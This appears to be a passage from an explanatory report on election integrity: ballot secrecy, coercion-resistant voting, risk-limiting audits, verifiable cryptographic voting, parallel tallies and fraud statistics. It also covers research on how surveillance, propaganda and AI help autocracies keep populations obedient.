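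If a reassuring letter can bring people to the polls, a frightening one could presumably keep them away. A party boss could scare voters by claiming that AI can now read their ballots, even if he had no such AI. Springer's study makes that lie more believable. Lutz accused Springer of making the problem worse by publicising it, though the flaw had been public since 2022.

### An open count and a secret vote

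Georgia released its cast-vote records so that anyone could check the count. Publishing such records need not expose many people's votes. *Privacy Violations in Election Results* (Kuriwaki, Lewis and Morse, 2023) examined the 2.1 million ballots cast in Maricopa County, Arizona, in 2020. It found that publishing every ballot record would have revealed at least one choice for 3,492 voters, or 0.17%. The county's existing reports, which give totals by precinct and voting method, already revealed at least one choice for 1,088 voters.

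Those voters are exposed because everyone in their group voted the same way. If a precinct reports ten in-person voters and ten votes for Trump, anyone with the list of who voted knows all ten choices. For a race between two candidates with no abstentions, the number of people a group can be expected to expose is

E = N × (wᴺ + (1 − w)ᴺ)

where N is the size of the group and w is the chance that a voter in it supports the leading candidate. With w at 0.7, a group of five exposes 0.85 voters on average, a group of ten exposes 0.28, and a group of 22 exposes fewer than 0.01.

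Merging small groups is therefore an effective remedy. Germany combines any precinct that has fewer than 50 votes with another one. In Maricopa, 86% of the exposed voters had cast provisional ballots or ballots limited to federal offices, which together made up 0.6% of all ballots. The county could have protected most of these voters by reporting those ballots in larger groups. Withholding details about small groups would have protected everyone, but it would also have affected more than 11,000 voters whose choices weren't exposed. North Carolina instead adds random numbers to some of its published results, so it has to warn people that the apparent winner may not be the real one.

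Counting votes in larger groups also makes it harder to punish a neighbourhood. Before Singapore's 1997 election, the government said it would give priority in renovating public housing to the areas that supported the ruling party most strongly. Officials counted votes in units small enough that the government could identify those areas without knowing how any individual had voted.

The low figure for Maricopa assumes that the records don't reveal the order in which people voted. Georgia's records did, so the state has to remove that information before it can publish records as safely. It could do this by installing the corrected software. Jefferson proposed another solution, storing the records sorted by the choices on them, as a dictionary sorts words. The published file would then contain no trace of the voting order, so no one could recover it, even knowing exactly how the records were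 sorted.

Officials can avoid the problem without new software by having voters drop their ballots into a locked box, then mixing the ballots before scanning them at one central location. Lutz (2022), in *The "DVSorder" Dominion Ballot Numbering Vulnerability*, recommended this within weeks of the disclosure and noted that the flaw mostly doesn't affect mail ballots. But with central scanning, voters lose the warning that a polling-place scanner can give them about a mistake while they can still correct it. Officials also have to guard the boxes while moving them.

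A detailed record can identify a voter in another way. Someone could order a voter to mark the minor races in an unusual pattern, then look for it in the record. *SOBA* (2011) proposes publishing each race separately when checking the count, so that the full pattern never appears.

Georgia chose mainly to restrict access to records. The secretary of state's office told counties to send it requests for certain records, so that it could black out or withhold the sensitive parts. In August the State Election Board rejected a proposed rule, *Rule 183-1-11-.01 Ballot Secrecy* (2026), that would have required updated software by 15 September. Some members doubted that they had the authority, and a lawyer for the secretary of state said the work would take months. The state and national Republican parties then proposed that poll workers shuffle the ballots before scanning them. *Georgia election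 board will not immediately move ahead with GOP plan* (Thanawala, 2026) reports that two Republican board members criticised the idea. A divided board voted for a software update on 1 October, according to WSB-TV's *Georgia election board votes to change software for voting machines* (2026), but by then the midterms were 33 days away.

Restricting access can stop a nosy neighbour but not officials. Crimmins and colleagues warned that the original records would remain exposed to insiders and data breaches until someone repaired the scanners. Kuriwaki and colleagues point out that withholding details after an election protects voters only from the public, although reformers introduced the secret ballot partly to protect them from the government. In November, Dufort and two others sued to stop a contractor that helps with Georgia's audit from receiving records that they say can still be traced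 to voters. The contractor says it removes an identifier from the files before they reach its server.

### Voting where someone can watch

Ballot secrecy protects voters less if they can give it up, because someone can then force them to. A voting system is coercion-resistant if voters can't prove how they voted, even if they want to. A polling booth comes close to this because officials make each person enter it alone. Phone cameras weaken that protection, and Italy banned phones from polling booths in 2008. But a photograph of a marked ballot doesn't prove how someone voted, since the voter may be able to ask for a replacement and mark it differently.

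When people vote at home, no official keeps a husband, employer or party worker out of the room. *The voting experience and beliefs about ballot secrecy* (2019) found that people who vote by mail feel that others can discover their choices.

Estonia deals with this by letting people vote again. Online voting lasts several days, and only the last online vote counts. A paper vote at a polling station replaces any online vote, and since 2021 people have been able to cast one on election day. A woman whose husband makes her vote for his party can obey while he watches and change her vote when he goes out. If he knows she can do this, he has less reason to force her. In 2005 Estonia's president challenged the rule because paper voters couldn't change their votes in the same way. The Supreme Court upheld it, reasoning that the chance to vote again protects online voters' freedom.

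The rule fails if the husband stays until voting closes or keeps her from reaching a polling station. If he takes her identity card and knows her codes, he can cast the last online vote himself. It also fails if she is too frightened to vote again or doesn't know she can. Watching someone for days takes far more effort than watching them vote once, so re-voting should make it hard for private individuals to coerce voters on a large scale. It gives much less protection to someone who lives with the person threatening them.

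Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson (2005) proposed giving voters fake credentials as well as a real one. A voter under threat can hand over a fake one, and the system appears to accept votes cast with it but doesn't count them. Merino and colleagues (2024) tested the idea in a mock election in Boston, reported in *E-Vote Your Conscience*. Of the 120 people who received an explanation of fake credentials, 96% understood them, but 10% mistakenly voted with a fake one. In a real election, those people would have lost their votes without knowing it.

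Letting voters check their votes can also let other people check them. Online voters in the Australian state of New South Wales could use their credentials to confirm that the system had recorded the right choice. *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015) points out that a vote buyer could pay for those credentials and a coercer could demand them. Estonia also lets online voters check their votes, but this proves little to anyone else because the voter can vote again afterwards.

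Re-voting offers little protection from the state. Estonian officials remove the voter's digital signature from each encrypted vote before they decrypt it, and several people hold separate parts of the decryption key. This protects voters as long as some of the people involved are honest. A government that controlled the servers and enough of the key holders could decrypt all the votes, including replacement votes, with the names still attached.

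## How can a false count be detected and corrected?

The secret ballot makes a false count harder to detect, because officials can't ask each voter whether the machine recorded the right choice. They need a record of the votes that doesn't depend on the machine.

Rivest and Wack (2006), a cryptographer at MIT and a specialist at the US standards agency NIST, named this requirement software independence. A voting system meets it if an undetected fault in its software can't cause an undetectable change in the result. A touchscreen machine without paper fails, while a scanner that reads hand-marked ballots passes because people can count the ballots themselves.

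Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, explained the idea with a thought experiment in which an attacker can secretly replace any software in the voting system. If that attacker could change the winner without fear of detection, the system depends on its software. The attacker already has unlimited skill, so it makes no difference whether it is a person or an AI model.

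Skill still helps an attacker who wants to crash scanners or corrupt voter lists. Rivest gives the example of a polling place that checks people in electronically and keeps no paper record of who came. Nobody could confirm that the number of ballots matched the number of voters without trusting the check-in software.

Software independence only makes it possible to detect a false count. If officials with a software-independent system lock up the ballots and never examine them, they can't tell whether the results are right.

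### A risk-limiting audit, step by step

Counting every ballot by hand is laborious because an American ballot may list dozens of contests and a large state has millions of ballots. A risk-limiting audit, which the statistician Philip Stark first described in 2008, is a hand check of randomly drawn paper ballots. If the reported winner actually lost, the audit has a guaranteed minimum chance of correcting the result. It can confirm the winner even if the totals are off by a few votes.

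The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will let a wrong winner stand. If the limit is 5% and the announced winner really lost, the audit has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full hand count. The chance that an audited result is wrong is usually far smaller than 5%, because most announced results are right before any audit.

Officials first check that no paper ballots are missing and that nobody has tampered with them. *Auditing Elections*, a set of university course notes, calls an audit that relies on untrustworthy paper "security theater" and lists the main checks. The number of ballots sent to a polling place should equal the number of voted, spoiled and unused ballots that come back, and there shouldn't be more voted ballots than signatures in the list of voters. Officials also inspect the seals on the ballot boxes and the log of who handled them.

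Next, officials draw up a ballot manifest, which lists every container and the number of ballots in it, and publish the machine results. They have to publish the results before anyone knows which ballots the audit will examine, or a cheat could correct only those records. Then they choose ballots at random. In Colorado, officials roll ten-sided dice in public and enter the numbers into a published formula, so anyone can work out which ballots the audit should examine.

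People then take out those ballots and read them by eye. If the sample supports the announced winner strongly enough, the audit stops. If it doesn't, they draw more ballots, and if the evidence never becomes strong enough, they count every ballot by hand. Only a full hand count can replace the machine result.

The audit's guarantee depends on an accurate manifest, which lists how many ballots are in each box. Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026), in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, give an example with 100 ballots in two boxes, where getting each box's size wrong by two ballots makes the loser look like the winner. If officials take the box sizes from the scanners, they are trusting the software again. But the researchers estimate that counting California's ballots by hand to get the sizes right would take nearly 14,000 hours.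 They propose weighing or measuring the stacks, then hand-counting a random selection of boxes to check the scanners' figures. For a race with a 3-point margin, that would cut one kind of audit in California to about 32 hours in total.

### How many ballots are enough?

The simplest kind of audit, called ballot polling, checks whether a random sample of paper ballots favours the announced winner, without using the machine's records. *The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (Zagórski, McClearn and colleagues, 2020) describes the rule that most such audits used at the time.

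Suppose the machines report that a candidate won by 55% to 45%. The auditors start with the number 1 and multiply it by 1.1 for each ballot they draw for the announced winner and by 0.9 for each ballot for the loser. They stop when the number reaches 20, which is 1 divided by the 5% risk limit. If the race was really a tie, the number stays at 1 on average, and the chance of it ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. If the reported shares are right, it grows by about half a percent per ballot and reaches 20 after roughly 600 ballots.

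A ballot comparison audit checks randomly drawn paper ballots against their own cast-vote records. If the announced winner leads by a margin m, as a share of all ballots, but really lost or tied, the records must overstate the lead by at least m. One wrong record can add at most two votes to the lead, by showing a vote for the loser as a vote for the winner, so at least a share m/2 of the records must be wrong. The chance that n random draws miss all of them is at most (1 − m/2)ⁿ. Setting this bound equal to the risk limit gives a sample size n of about 2 ln(1/risk limit) / m.

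In practice auditors use 2.08 instead of 2. The derivation in *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits* shows that with exactly 2, a single ballot that the scanner had switched from the loser to the winner would force a full hand count. The slightly larger sample allows for an occasional error of that kind.

For a race between two candidates in which the auditors find no discrepancies, the approximate sample sizes are:

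- checking ballots alone: 2 ln(1/risk) / m²
- comparing ballots with their records: 2.08 ln(1/risk) / m

| Margin | Ballots alone, 5% risk limit | Ballots compared with records, 5% risk limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 600 | 62 |
| 5 points | 2,400 | 125 |
| 2 points | 15,000 | 310 |
| 1 point | 60,000 | 620 |

A polling audit needs many more ballots in a close race because it has to detect a small lead in a noisy sample. Noise shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so halving the margin quadruples the number of ballots needed. A comparison audit looks for errors instead, and since a working scanner makes very few, halving the margin only doubles the number.

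Lindeman and Stark's standard 2012 introduction to these audits gives a comparison sample of 4.8 / m, or 48 ballots for a 10-point margin. This is lower than 62 because they used a 10% risk limit, and 2.08 times ln(10) is 4.8. At the same risk limit, the polling formula gives about 460 ballots for a 10-point margin and 46,000 for a 1-point margin, close to the averages of about 469 and 46,000 listed by Zagórski and colleagues.

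Real audits often need more ballots. The polling figures are averages, and Zagórski and colleagues calculate that at a 1-point margin and a 10% risk limit, half of all audits would finish within about 33,000 ballots, while one in ten would need more than 96,000. Comparison samples grow when scanners make mistakes. Glazer, Spertus and Stark (2020) assume in *More style, less work* that one record in a thousand overstates the winner's lead by one vote, which raises the figures for a 5% risk limit to 64 ballots at a 10-point margin and 721 at a 1-point margin. Fuller and colleagues allow for more kinds of error and aim for a 90% chance of finishing in one round. For a 1-point margin in Connecticut, they estimate 1,020 ballots by comparison and 89,000 by polling.

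The sample size needed hardly depends on the number of ballots cast, except in small elections. A sample of 60,000 is a small share of the ballots in California, where 16 million people voted in 2024. But Fuller and colleagues find that in an average congressional district with a half-point margin, ballot polling would require examining every ballot.

Comparison needs the fewest ballots, but auditors have to find the paper ballot that matches each record. Scanners at polling places drop ballots into a bin in no particular order, partly to protect secrecy, so finding one could mean searching a whole box. Fuller and colleagues suggest that auditors instead pick a random ballot, read an identifier the scanner printed on it, and look up the matching record. Auditors would also have to check for duplicate identifiers, which could hide false records. For a 1-point margin in Connecticut, this method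 would take about 40,000 ballots, less than half as many as polling.

Georgia compares whole batches of ballots with the machine's subtotals. This method doesn't need records of individual ballots, but it requires far more counting. The state's audit of the 2024 presidential race, where the margin was 2.2 points, covered 753,651 ballots. Its 2022 audit covered more than 231,000 ballot cards, and Stark (2023) calculated that a newer method could have done the same audit with about 1,300.

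### Who runs these audits in 2026

Movement Advancement Project's *Risk Limiting Audits Required* (2026), a count by an American think tank, lists 16 US states as conducting risk-limiting audits as of June 2026. About 49% of the country's eligible voters live in those states, according to the think tank's *Risk Limiting Audits*. The audits are less established than these figures suggest, because only seven of the states (Colorado, Georgia, Maryland, Nevada, Rhode Island, Texas and Virginia) are listed as requiring them. Pennsylvania conducts them, four states merely allow them, and four have pilot programmes, including Connecticut, which will require the audits from 2027.

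Most other states check their results in some way. In a federal survey about 2024, 68.4% of states reported requiring a traditional manual audit, and 24% reported requiring a risk-limiting one (Election Assistance Commission, 2026). Traditional audits often examine a fixed share of ballots or precincts, which can be far too little in a close race even if it is more than enough in a landslide. Some states don't require a full hand count when the sample shows problems. The United States has no national standard for audits (Election Assistance Commission, *Election Audits Across the United States*, 2025).

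A state that requires risk-limiting audits may not apply them to every race. Maryland requires them for at least one statewide contest after each statewide election and leaves local contests to the discretion of local boards, according to the Maryland General Assembly. A rigged election for sheriff could therefore go unaudited even if an audit confirmed the governor's victory. Many countries outside the United States have less need for these audits because they count paper ballots by hand in front of party observers.

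### When the paper itself is wrong

An audit compares the announced result with the paper ballots, so it can't detect an error that is already on the paper. If someone stuffs a ballot box or replaces its contents, a perfect hand count will confirm the wrong winner. The same is true if a rigged ballot-marking device prints the wrong choices, and only the voters could notice that error.

*Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, by Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues, describes a mock election in which Halderman and his students tested how often voters would notice an altered printout. At two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan, 241 people used real voting machines and a ballot from a recent election, believing they were testing a new kind of machine. The researchers had altered one race on every printout. Without prompting, only 40% of participants looked over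 their printout, and 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong.

Reminders helped a little. When poll workers asked people to check the printout before scanning it, about 14% noticed the change. A spoken reminder combined with a written list of candidates to vote for worked best, and 73% of the people who followed the list reported the error. But in a real election most people don't bring a list, and those who do may be the ones who would have checked anyway.

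Two smaller studies help explain why people don't check. Princeton CITP's *Why voters should mark ballots by hand* reports that at a real polling place, half the voters didn't inspect their printout and the rest looked at it for an average of 3.9 seconds, although it listed 18 contests. In the Center for Civic Design's *How voters review and verify ballots*, fewer than half of the 35 participants realised that officials would count the printed paper as their vote, and some took it for a receipt.

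People can spot errors when they try. In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, Kortum, Byrne and colleagues required participants to compare their printouts with a list, and the participants made only four mistakes across 1,440 contests. So the low detection rates seem to come mainly from people not looking, and officials might be able to change that with better instructions.

Bernhard and colleagues also modelled what would happen in an actual attack. Suppose rigged devices reverse a race with margin m, and a fraction r of the affected voters notice and correct their ballots. A polling place with V voters would then receive about

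V × m/2 × r / (1 − r)

complaints. With 1,000 voters and a 1-point margin, that is 20 complaints if voters catch 80% of the errors and 1.25 if they catch 20%. If they catch only 6.6%, as in the unprompted mock election, there would be about one complaint for every three polling places. Officials could easily put so few complaints down to voters' own mistakes.

Even many complaints wouldn't reveal who had won. Stark (2020), in *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits*, points out that officials can't tell a machine's misprint from a voter's mistake, and argues that auditing these printouts can't limit the risk of a wrong outcome. Officials also couldn't recover the choices of voters who hadn't noticed a misprint, so they might have to hold the election again. Rivest had classed such devices as software-independent on the assumption that enough voters would check their printouts.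 The later experiments make that assumption doubtful, at least when voters aren't strongly prompted to check.

This matters in Georgia, where most people who vote in person use ballot-marking devices. The state's huge 2024 audit is good evidence that the scanners counted the printouts correctly, but it can't show that the printouts matched voters' choices. Many security researchers want most people to mark ballots by hand, with the devices kept for those who need them. But in the Center for Civic Design's study, only 1 of the 11 people who made a mistake by hand fixed it, compared with 11 of the 16 who made one on a device.

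### What cryptography can prove

Cryptographers have developed end-to-end verifiable voting, which lets voters check that the system recorded their vote and lets anyone check the tally, without relying on paper records held by officials. Helios, a free web-based system from 2008, does this for universities and professional societies. ElectionGuard, a set of software tools Microsoft released in 2019, adds the same kind of check to other voting equipment. Swiss Post's internet voting system uses related methods.

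A Helios voter fills in a ballot on a web page, and the browser encrypts it and displays a tracking code. The voter can then either cast the ballot or challenge it. If the voter challenges it, the browser has to reveal how it encrypted the vote, and independent software can check that the encrypted vote matches the voter's choice. That ballot is no longer secret, so the voter discards it and makes another. Cheating software has to commit to an encrypted vote before the voter decides whether to challenge it. If one voter in a hundred challenges at random, the chance of altering 500 votes without any of them being challenged is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. After voting, people can look for their tracking codes on a public list. Swiss voters instead compare the codes on their screens with the ones that arrived by post.

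The public can check the total without seeing anyone's vote. In a simplified example, three people vote 1, 0 and 1 for a candidate, and each hides their vote by adding a secret number to it. The secret numbers are 40, 17 and 25, so the public list shows 41, 17 and 26, which add up to 84. If the people who hold the keys reveal only that the secret numbers add up to 82, everyone can work out that the candidate received two votes, but not who cast them. Helios and ElectionGuard use encryption that similarly allows encrypted votes to be combined into an encrypted total.

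Mathematical proofs prevent cheating at each stage. Every encrypted vote comes with a proof that it contains a 0 or a 1, without revealing which, so nobody can submit a vote that counts as 500. The key holders also have to prove that they decrypted the total correctly. In the Swiss system, several computers instead shuffle and re-encrypt the votes in turn. Each computer has to prove that it didn't add, drop or change any votes, and auditors check the proofs.

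The proofs show that the announced total matches the encrypted votes on the list, but not that eligible people cast those votes. Dishonest officials could add ballots undetected in the names of people who didn't vote, unless someone compares the list with a trustworthy record of who did. And if few voters challenge their ballots or compare their codes, a device that changes votes before encrypting them may go unnoticed, much like a ballot-marking device that misprints.

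The proofs also have to be sound. The flaw researchers found in the Swiss system in 2019 would have let a false count come with a proof that looked valid. Few citizens could have found it themselves, which worries people who think elections should be understandable as well as secure. In 2009 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that ordinary citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election without expert knowledge, and found that the country's voting computers didn't allow this.

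These systems are also harder to use and easier to break by accident. When Acemyan and colleagues tested Helios and two similar systems in 2014, participants successfully cast only 58% of their ballots. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members include many of the people who invent such methods, had to repeat its Helios election because one of the three key holders had lost his key. Basel-Stadt's undecryptable votes a few months later were a more serious case of the same weakness. Public elections seem safest when they use cryptography alongside paper. Fulton, a small town in Wisconsin, did this in ElectionGuard's first public trial in 2020, when officials also counted the paper ballots by hand.

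### When the authorities falsify the result

A government that controls the election authority can refuse to allow audits or proofs, so its opponents need evidence of their own. They can get it from a parallel tally, in which observers copy the result at each polling station and add up the figures independently. Falsifying thousands of local results in front of rival parties is much harder than changing one national total in an office.

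Venezuela's voting machines print a tally sheet when the polls close, and party witnesses are entitled to copies. Before the presidential election of July 2024, the opposition recruited witnesses for polling stations across the country and set up places to scan the sheets. Officials at some stations refused to hand over copies, but within days the opposition had published sheets from about 25,000 of the roughly 30,000 machines on a website where voters could look up the sheet from their own machine.

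The published sheets showed about 7.3 million votes for Edmundo González and 3.3 million for Nicolás Maduro. The machines without published sheets would have recorded about 2 million more votes if turnout there was similar, so Maduro would have lost even if all of those votes were for him. A panel of United Nations election experts examined a small sample of the published sheets and found that they had the security features of genuine ones.

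The opposition had detected the false count almost perfectly but had no way to correct it. The government called the sheets forgeries, though it never produced a rival set, and said a cyberattack had kept it from publishing detailed results. Many Venezuelans protested, and the government said it had arrested more than 2,000 people. In August the supreme court, which Maduro's allies controlled, declared him the winner. González fled to Spain in September, and Maduro began a new term in January 2025. When American forces seized Maduro a year later, his vice-president took over, not González.

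In other countries, soldiers or judges helped overturn a disputed result. In the Philippines in 1986, a volunteer group's parallel tally showed Corazon Aquino ahead while the official count favoured President Ferdinand Marcos. Part of the army rebelled, huge crowds protected the rebels, and Marcos fled less than three weeks after the vote. In Malawi, judges annulled the 2019 presidential election over widespread irregularities, including tally sheets altered with correction fluid, and the opposition won the new election in 2020. The evidence was messier than in Venezuela, but the judges were independent and the army protected them.

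AI could help a parallel tally by reading thousands of photographed tally sheets in an hour. It could also produce thousands of convincing forgeries for either side, which would give a government another reason to dismiss real sheets. It would therefore become more important for several parties to hold copies with signatures and machine-generated codes.

### Can statistics reveal fraud?

The Venezuelan council's first announcement gave Maduro 5,150,092 of 10,058,774 votes, González 4,445,978 and the other candidates 462,704. Strangely, these are exactly 51.2%, 44.2% and 4.6% of the total, to the nearest vote. Percentages with one decimal place are about 10,000 votes apart for a total this size, so a real count would have about a one in 10,000 chance of matching one. The chance that two candidates' counts would both match is about one in 100 million.

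Somebody almost certainly calculated the vote counts from the percentages. The percentages may have been invented, but a careless press officer with only a genuine total and rounded percentages could have produced the same figures. The tally sheets are much stronger evidence, because they record how people voted.

In 2016, Kobak, Shpilkin and Pshenichnikov reported a related pattern in Russia. Turnout or a leading candidate's share was a whole-number percentage, such as 85% or 90%, at more polling stations than their simulations showed would occur by chance. The excess is hard to explain innocently, since voters can't coordinate to produce a round number, but officials told to reach a target can.

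Tests based on Benford's law are easier to misuse. The law is that in many collections of numbers, about 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. After the 2020 US election, people claimed that Joe Biden's precinct totals in Chicago broke this law and must therefore be false. But the law works for numbers that range from tens to many thousands, and precinct totals vary less than that because officials draw precincts to be roughly equal in size. If most precincts have about 500 voters and a candidate wins about 80% of them, most totals will begin with a 3 or a 4 even in an honest election. Deckert, Myagkov and Ordeshook had already shown in 2011 that tests based on Benford's law can flag honest elections and miss rigged ones.

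Even a valid statistical test for fraud produces false alarms. A test that wrongly flags 5% of honest results would flag about 150 of the more than 3,000 US counties even if nobody had cheated. Someone who tries several tests and reports only the most suspicious result can make almost any election look rigged, and AI can run hundreds of tests quickly. Such tests are more useful for choosing which ballot boxes to open than for deciding who won.

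A mistaken test for fraud can do serious damage, as it did in Bolivia. In October 2019 President Evo Morales's lead passed the 10 points he needed to avoid a run-off only as the last votes came in. Observers from the Organization of American States called the change in trend hard to explain. Protests spread, police mutinied, and in November Morales resigned after the head of the armed forces urged him to go, then left the country. Idrobo, Kronick and Rodríguez later found that the late votes came largely from rural areas and regions that favoured Morales, and that the apparent sudden jump in his share resulted from errors in the observers' analysis. Their study didn't address the observers' other findings, which included undisclosed computer servers and forged signatures on tally sheets.

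## Have surveillance and propaganda kept populations obedient, and what would AI change?

A government caught falsifying an election can stay in power if enough people keep obeying it, as Venezuela's did in 2024. Obedience is hard to study while a dictatorship lasts, because frightened people may not answer surveys honestly. Researchers have used indirect evidence instead, including secret police archives, records of police purchases, lists of political prisoners and leaked propaganda emails.

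### What informers did to East Germany

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, ran one of the densest surveillance networks in history. In the 1980s, about one in a hundred East Germans was an unofficial informer who kept an ordinary job and secretly reported on friends, neighbours and colleagues.

Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019), in *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, tested how Stasi surveillance affected people after East Germany had ceased to exist. They compared counties on opposite sides of the Stasi's district borders, because the Stasi might have recruited more informers where people were already discontented. Each district office ran surveillance in its own way, while the government in East Berlin decided nearly everything else, so neighbouring counties could be much alike except in how many informers they had.

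Where the density of informers was one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation is roughly how far a typical figure lies from the average), people later trusted strangers 0.1 standard deviations less. They also earned €84 a month less and spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed. They took less interest in politics and were less likely to intend to vote.

People who don't trust each other find it harder to protest together, so surveillance could protect a ruler even if it changed nobody's opinion of the government. But the study measures how people behaved once they were free, so it doesn't show how obedient they had been before.

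Informers alone never kept East Germans obedient. Some 2.7 million people, about a fifth of the population, left between 1949 and 1961, and the government stopped them only by building the Berlin Wall and ordering soldiers to shoot people who tried to cross. The regime still had its informers in 1989, but it fell after huge crowds protested and the Soviet Union, whose tanks had crushed an uprising in 1953, did not intervene.

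### Arrests and protests in China

Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that when a dictator can't tell committed opponents from people with mild complaints, the cheapest way to keep both groups quiet is often to give everyone better public services. The services are meant to keep people with mild complaints from joining the committed opponents. A dictator who can identify the committed opponents can arrest them instead and spend less on everyone else.

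Xu tested this on China's Golden Shield Project, a police system that reached different places at different times. Its first phase, which ended in 2005, linked databases of residents to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone on a blacklist bought a ticket to Beijing to petition the central government, the system alerted the local police, who went to stop them. A later phase added street cameras.

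Counties where the first phase was complete spent 4% to 12% more on public security than they otherwise would have, and less on welfare and other public services. In counties that piloted the cameras, police arrested about 0.1 more political activists a year. The average was only 0.13 per county, so arrests nearly doubled. The arrest data came largely from human rights groups, which can't learn about every case. The increase also doesn't show that people became more obedient, only that the police became more active.

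*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examined whether facial recognition reduced protest. A simple comparison would be misleading here too, because police bought more of the software after unrest. The researchers therefore used the weather, which makes protests more or less likely for reasons unrelated to politics. If the software works, weather that usually encourages protest should lead to less protest where police have more of the software than where they have less.

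A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter, and AI combined with high-resolution cameras cut it by about half. Cameras without the software made no detectable difference. AI bought by other government departments didn't either, so the result doesn't just reflect better-run places buying more technology. A year after buying the software, police forces were hiring fewer people, and more of their recruits worked at desks. This is some of the best evidence that AI can replace part of the labour a ruler needs.

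The study covered 9,267 episodes of unrest, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT Study Reveals How AI Helps China's Authoritarian Regime Stay in Control*, but the estimate of a quarter is still uncertain. Its statistical significance is borderline in the simplest version of the analysis, though clearer in versions that account for local population size. The data also came from news reports, which censors can affect. Beraja and colleagues say their findings don't mean China owes its stability mainly to AI.

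The effect of surveillance on everyday behaviour may wear off. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, argue that surveillance in China makes people follow routine rules more closely, but that they get used to it and revise their estimate of the risk. People eventually stop noticing a camera that never leads to a fine. AI could slow this by making punishment more reliable, since software can check far more footage than police officers can.

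### Changing the subject

King, Pan and Roberts (2017), in *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, found that the government mostly did not argue with its critics online, although journalists and academics had believed for years that it paid people to do so. They analysed emails leaked from the internet propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people, and identified 43,757 posts that the office's commentators had written in 2013 and 2014 while posing as ordinary citizens.

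Most of the posts were cheerful messages about China, the Communist Party's revolutionary history or other patriotic subjects, and they came in coordinated bursts. Almost none defended the government against criticism. The researchers think the aim was to distract people from discussions that could lead to protest.

The researchers estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year across China. Scaling up the leaked posts by population alone would give only about 70 million, so the higher figure depends heavily on assumptions about posts outside the leak. The study documents what the government tried to do, but the researchers could not measure how readers reacted, so they could not tell whether it worked.

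AI is well suited to distracting people, because a cheerful post only has to take up space at the right moment. A chatbot that argues with someone has to change their mind, and the effect fades within months. A government that controls the platforms can also make sure people see the distracting posts, which foreign influence operations usually can't.

### Fear or popularity?

The typical dictator of the twentieth century killed or imprisoned thousands and wanted the public to know. *Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) argues that rule by open violence has largely given way to rule by manipulating information. Many newer autocrats came to office through elections and keep the appearance of democracy. They harass particular opponents, accuse them of invented crimes and encourage them to emigrate. If they kill, they try to hide it, because open brutality would spoil the impression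 that people support them.

Guriev and Treisman model this in *A theory of informational autocracy* (2020). Citizens can't directly observe whether their leader is competent, so they judge from their living standards, propaganda, and what better-informed people say in independent media. They overthrow a leader they think is incompetent. The leader can pay for propaganda, censorship, favours to the informed elite, or police, but all of these use money that could have raised living standards.

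If AI made censorship and propaganda cheaper, a leader in this model could keep the same control and spend more on the public. In an earlier version, *How Modern Dictators Survive*, incompetent dictators can survive as long as economic shocks aren't too large, and may even gain a reputation for competence while living standards fall. But propaganda can't hide a severe enough crisis from people who are living through it.

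One objection is that a government may use little violence because fear has already made its opponents flee or fall silent. Xu's results also fit the argument poorly, since better information led Chinese officials to arrest more people. And two of the most important autocracies have used a great deal of open repression. China detained huge numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang, and since 2022 Russians have faced up to 15 years in prison for spreading "false information" about the army. Guriev and Treisman have themselves described Vladimir Putin as moving back toward rule by fear.

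An autocrat's true popularity is hard to measure, but researchers can ask about it indirectly. In 2015 Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues gave some Russians a list of politicians and asked only how many they supported. Others got the same list with Putin added. The difference between the two average answers estimates the share who supported Putin, without anyone having to reveal their own view of him. The estimate was about 80%, only slightly lower than when people answered directly. Later surveys gave lower figures, but the team warned that the method may understate support.

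So most of Putin's support seems to have been real, at least in 2015. That doesn't show that propaganda created it, because the survey came a year after Russia annexed Crimea, which was popular with Russians. The survey also can't show what the same people would have thought if independent television and a serious opposition had been free to criticise him.

### Where governments already use AI

Several authoritarian governments now use AI to identify people. *AI in an iron grip*, an article by the Russian investigative outlet The Insider, reports that police in Belarus have searched old footage of the 2020 and 2021 protests and arrested participants years later. Crowds have protected their members because police couldn't catch everyone on the day. If police can identify people afterwards, joining a large crowd is less safe, so people's thresholds, in Granovetter's terms, should rise.

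When the arrest of Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, set off protests in 2025, Turkish security services matched street footage with social media profiles. The Insider reports that this helped them detain about 2,000 protesters and journalists, although it isn't clear how many they would have detained without it.

In Iran, cameras linked to a biometric passport database reportedly identify women without headscarves, and the system then issues fines, blocks bank accounts and sends court summonses. Many women in Tehran were still going out with their hair uncovered in 2025. Automatic detection doesn't guarantee obedience when many people are willing to break the same rule.

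China has gone furthest, with more than 600 million cameras and some software that can recognise people by how they walk. AI has also taken over much of the work of online censors. Chinese internet users used to get round automatic filters with puns, sarcasm or pictures of upside-down text, which only a human moderator could understand. Models can now read most of these, so companies need fewer moderators.

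Russia has struggled to do the same. By May 2026 only about 7% of its 15 million cameras were connected to AI. Its security service, the FSB, ordered a system called Spider to scan the news for political activists and signs of protest, but the contractor couldn't make it work and the project stopped. The government had the will and the money. The contractor had won large state contracts through its connections with former officials. AI doesn't remove this kind of corruption, which is common in autocracies.

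The Insider's descriptions are better evidence of what these governments are trying to do than of how well it works, because police forces and their suppliers both benefit from exaggerating. Exaggerated claims can themselves keep people at home, just as a false claim that AI can read ballots could.

### How the three means could help one another

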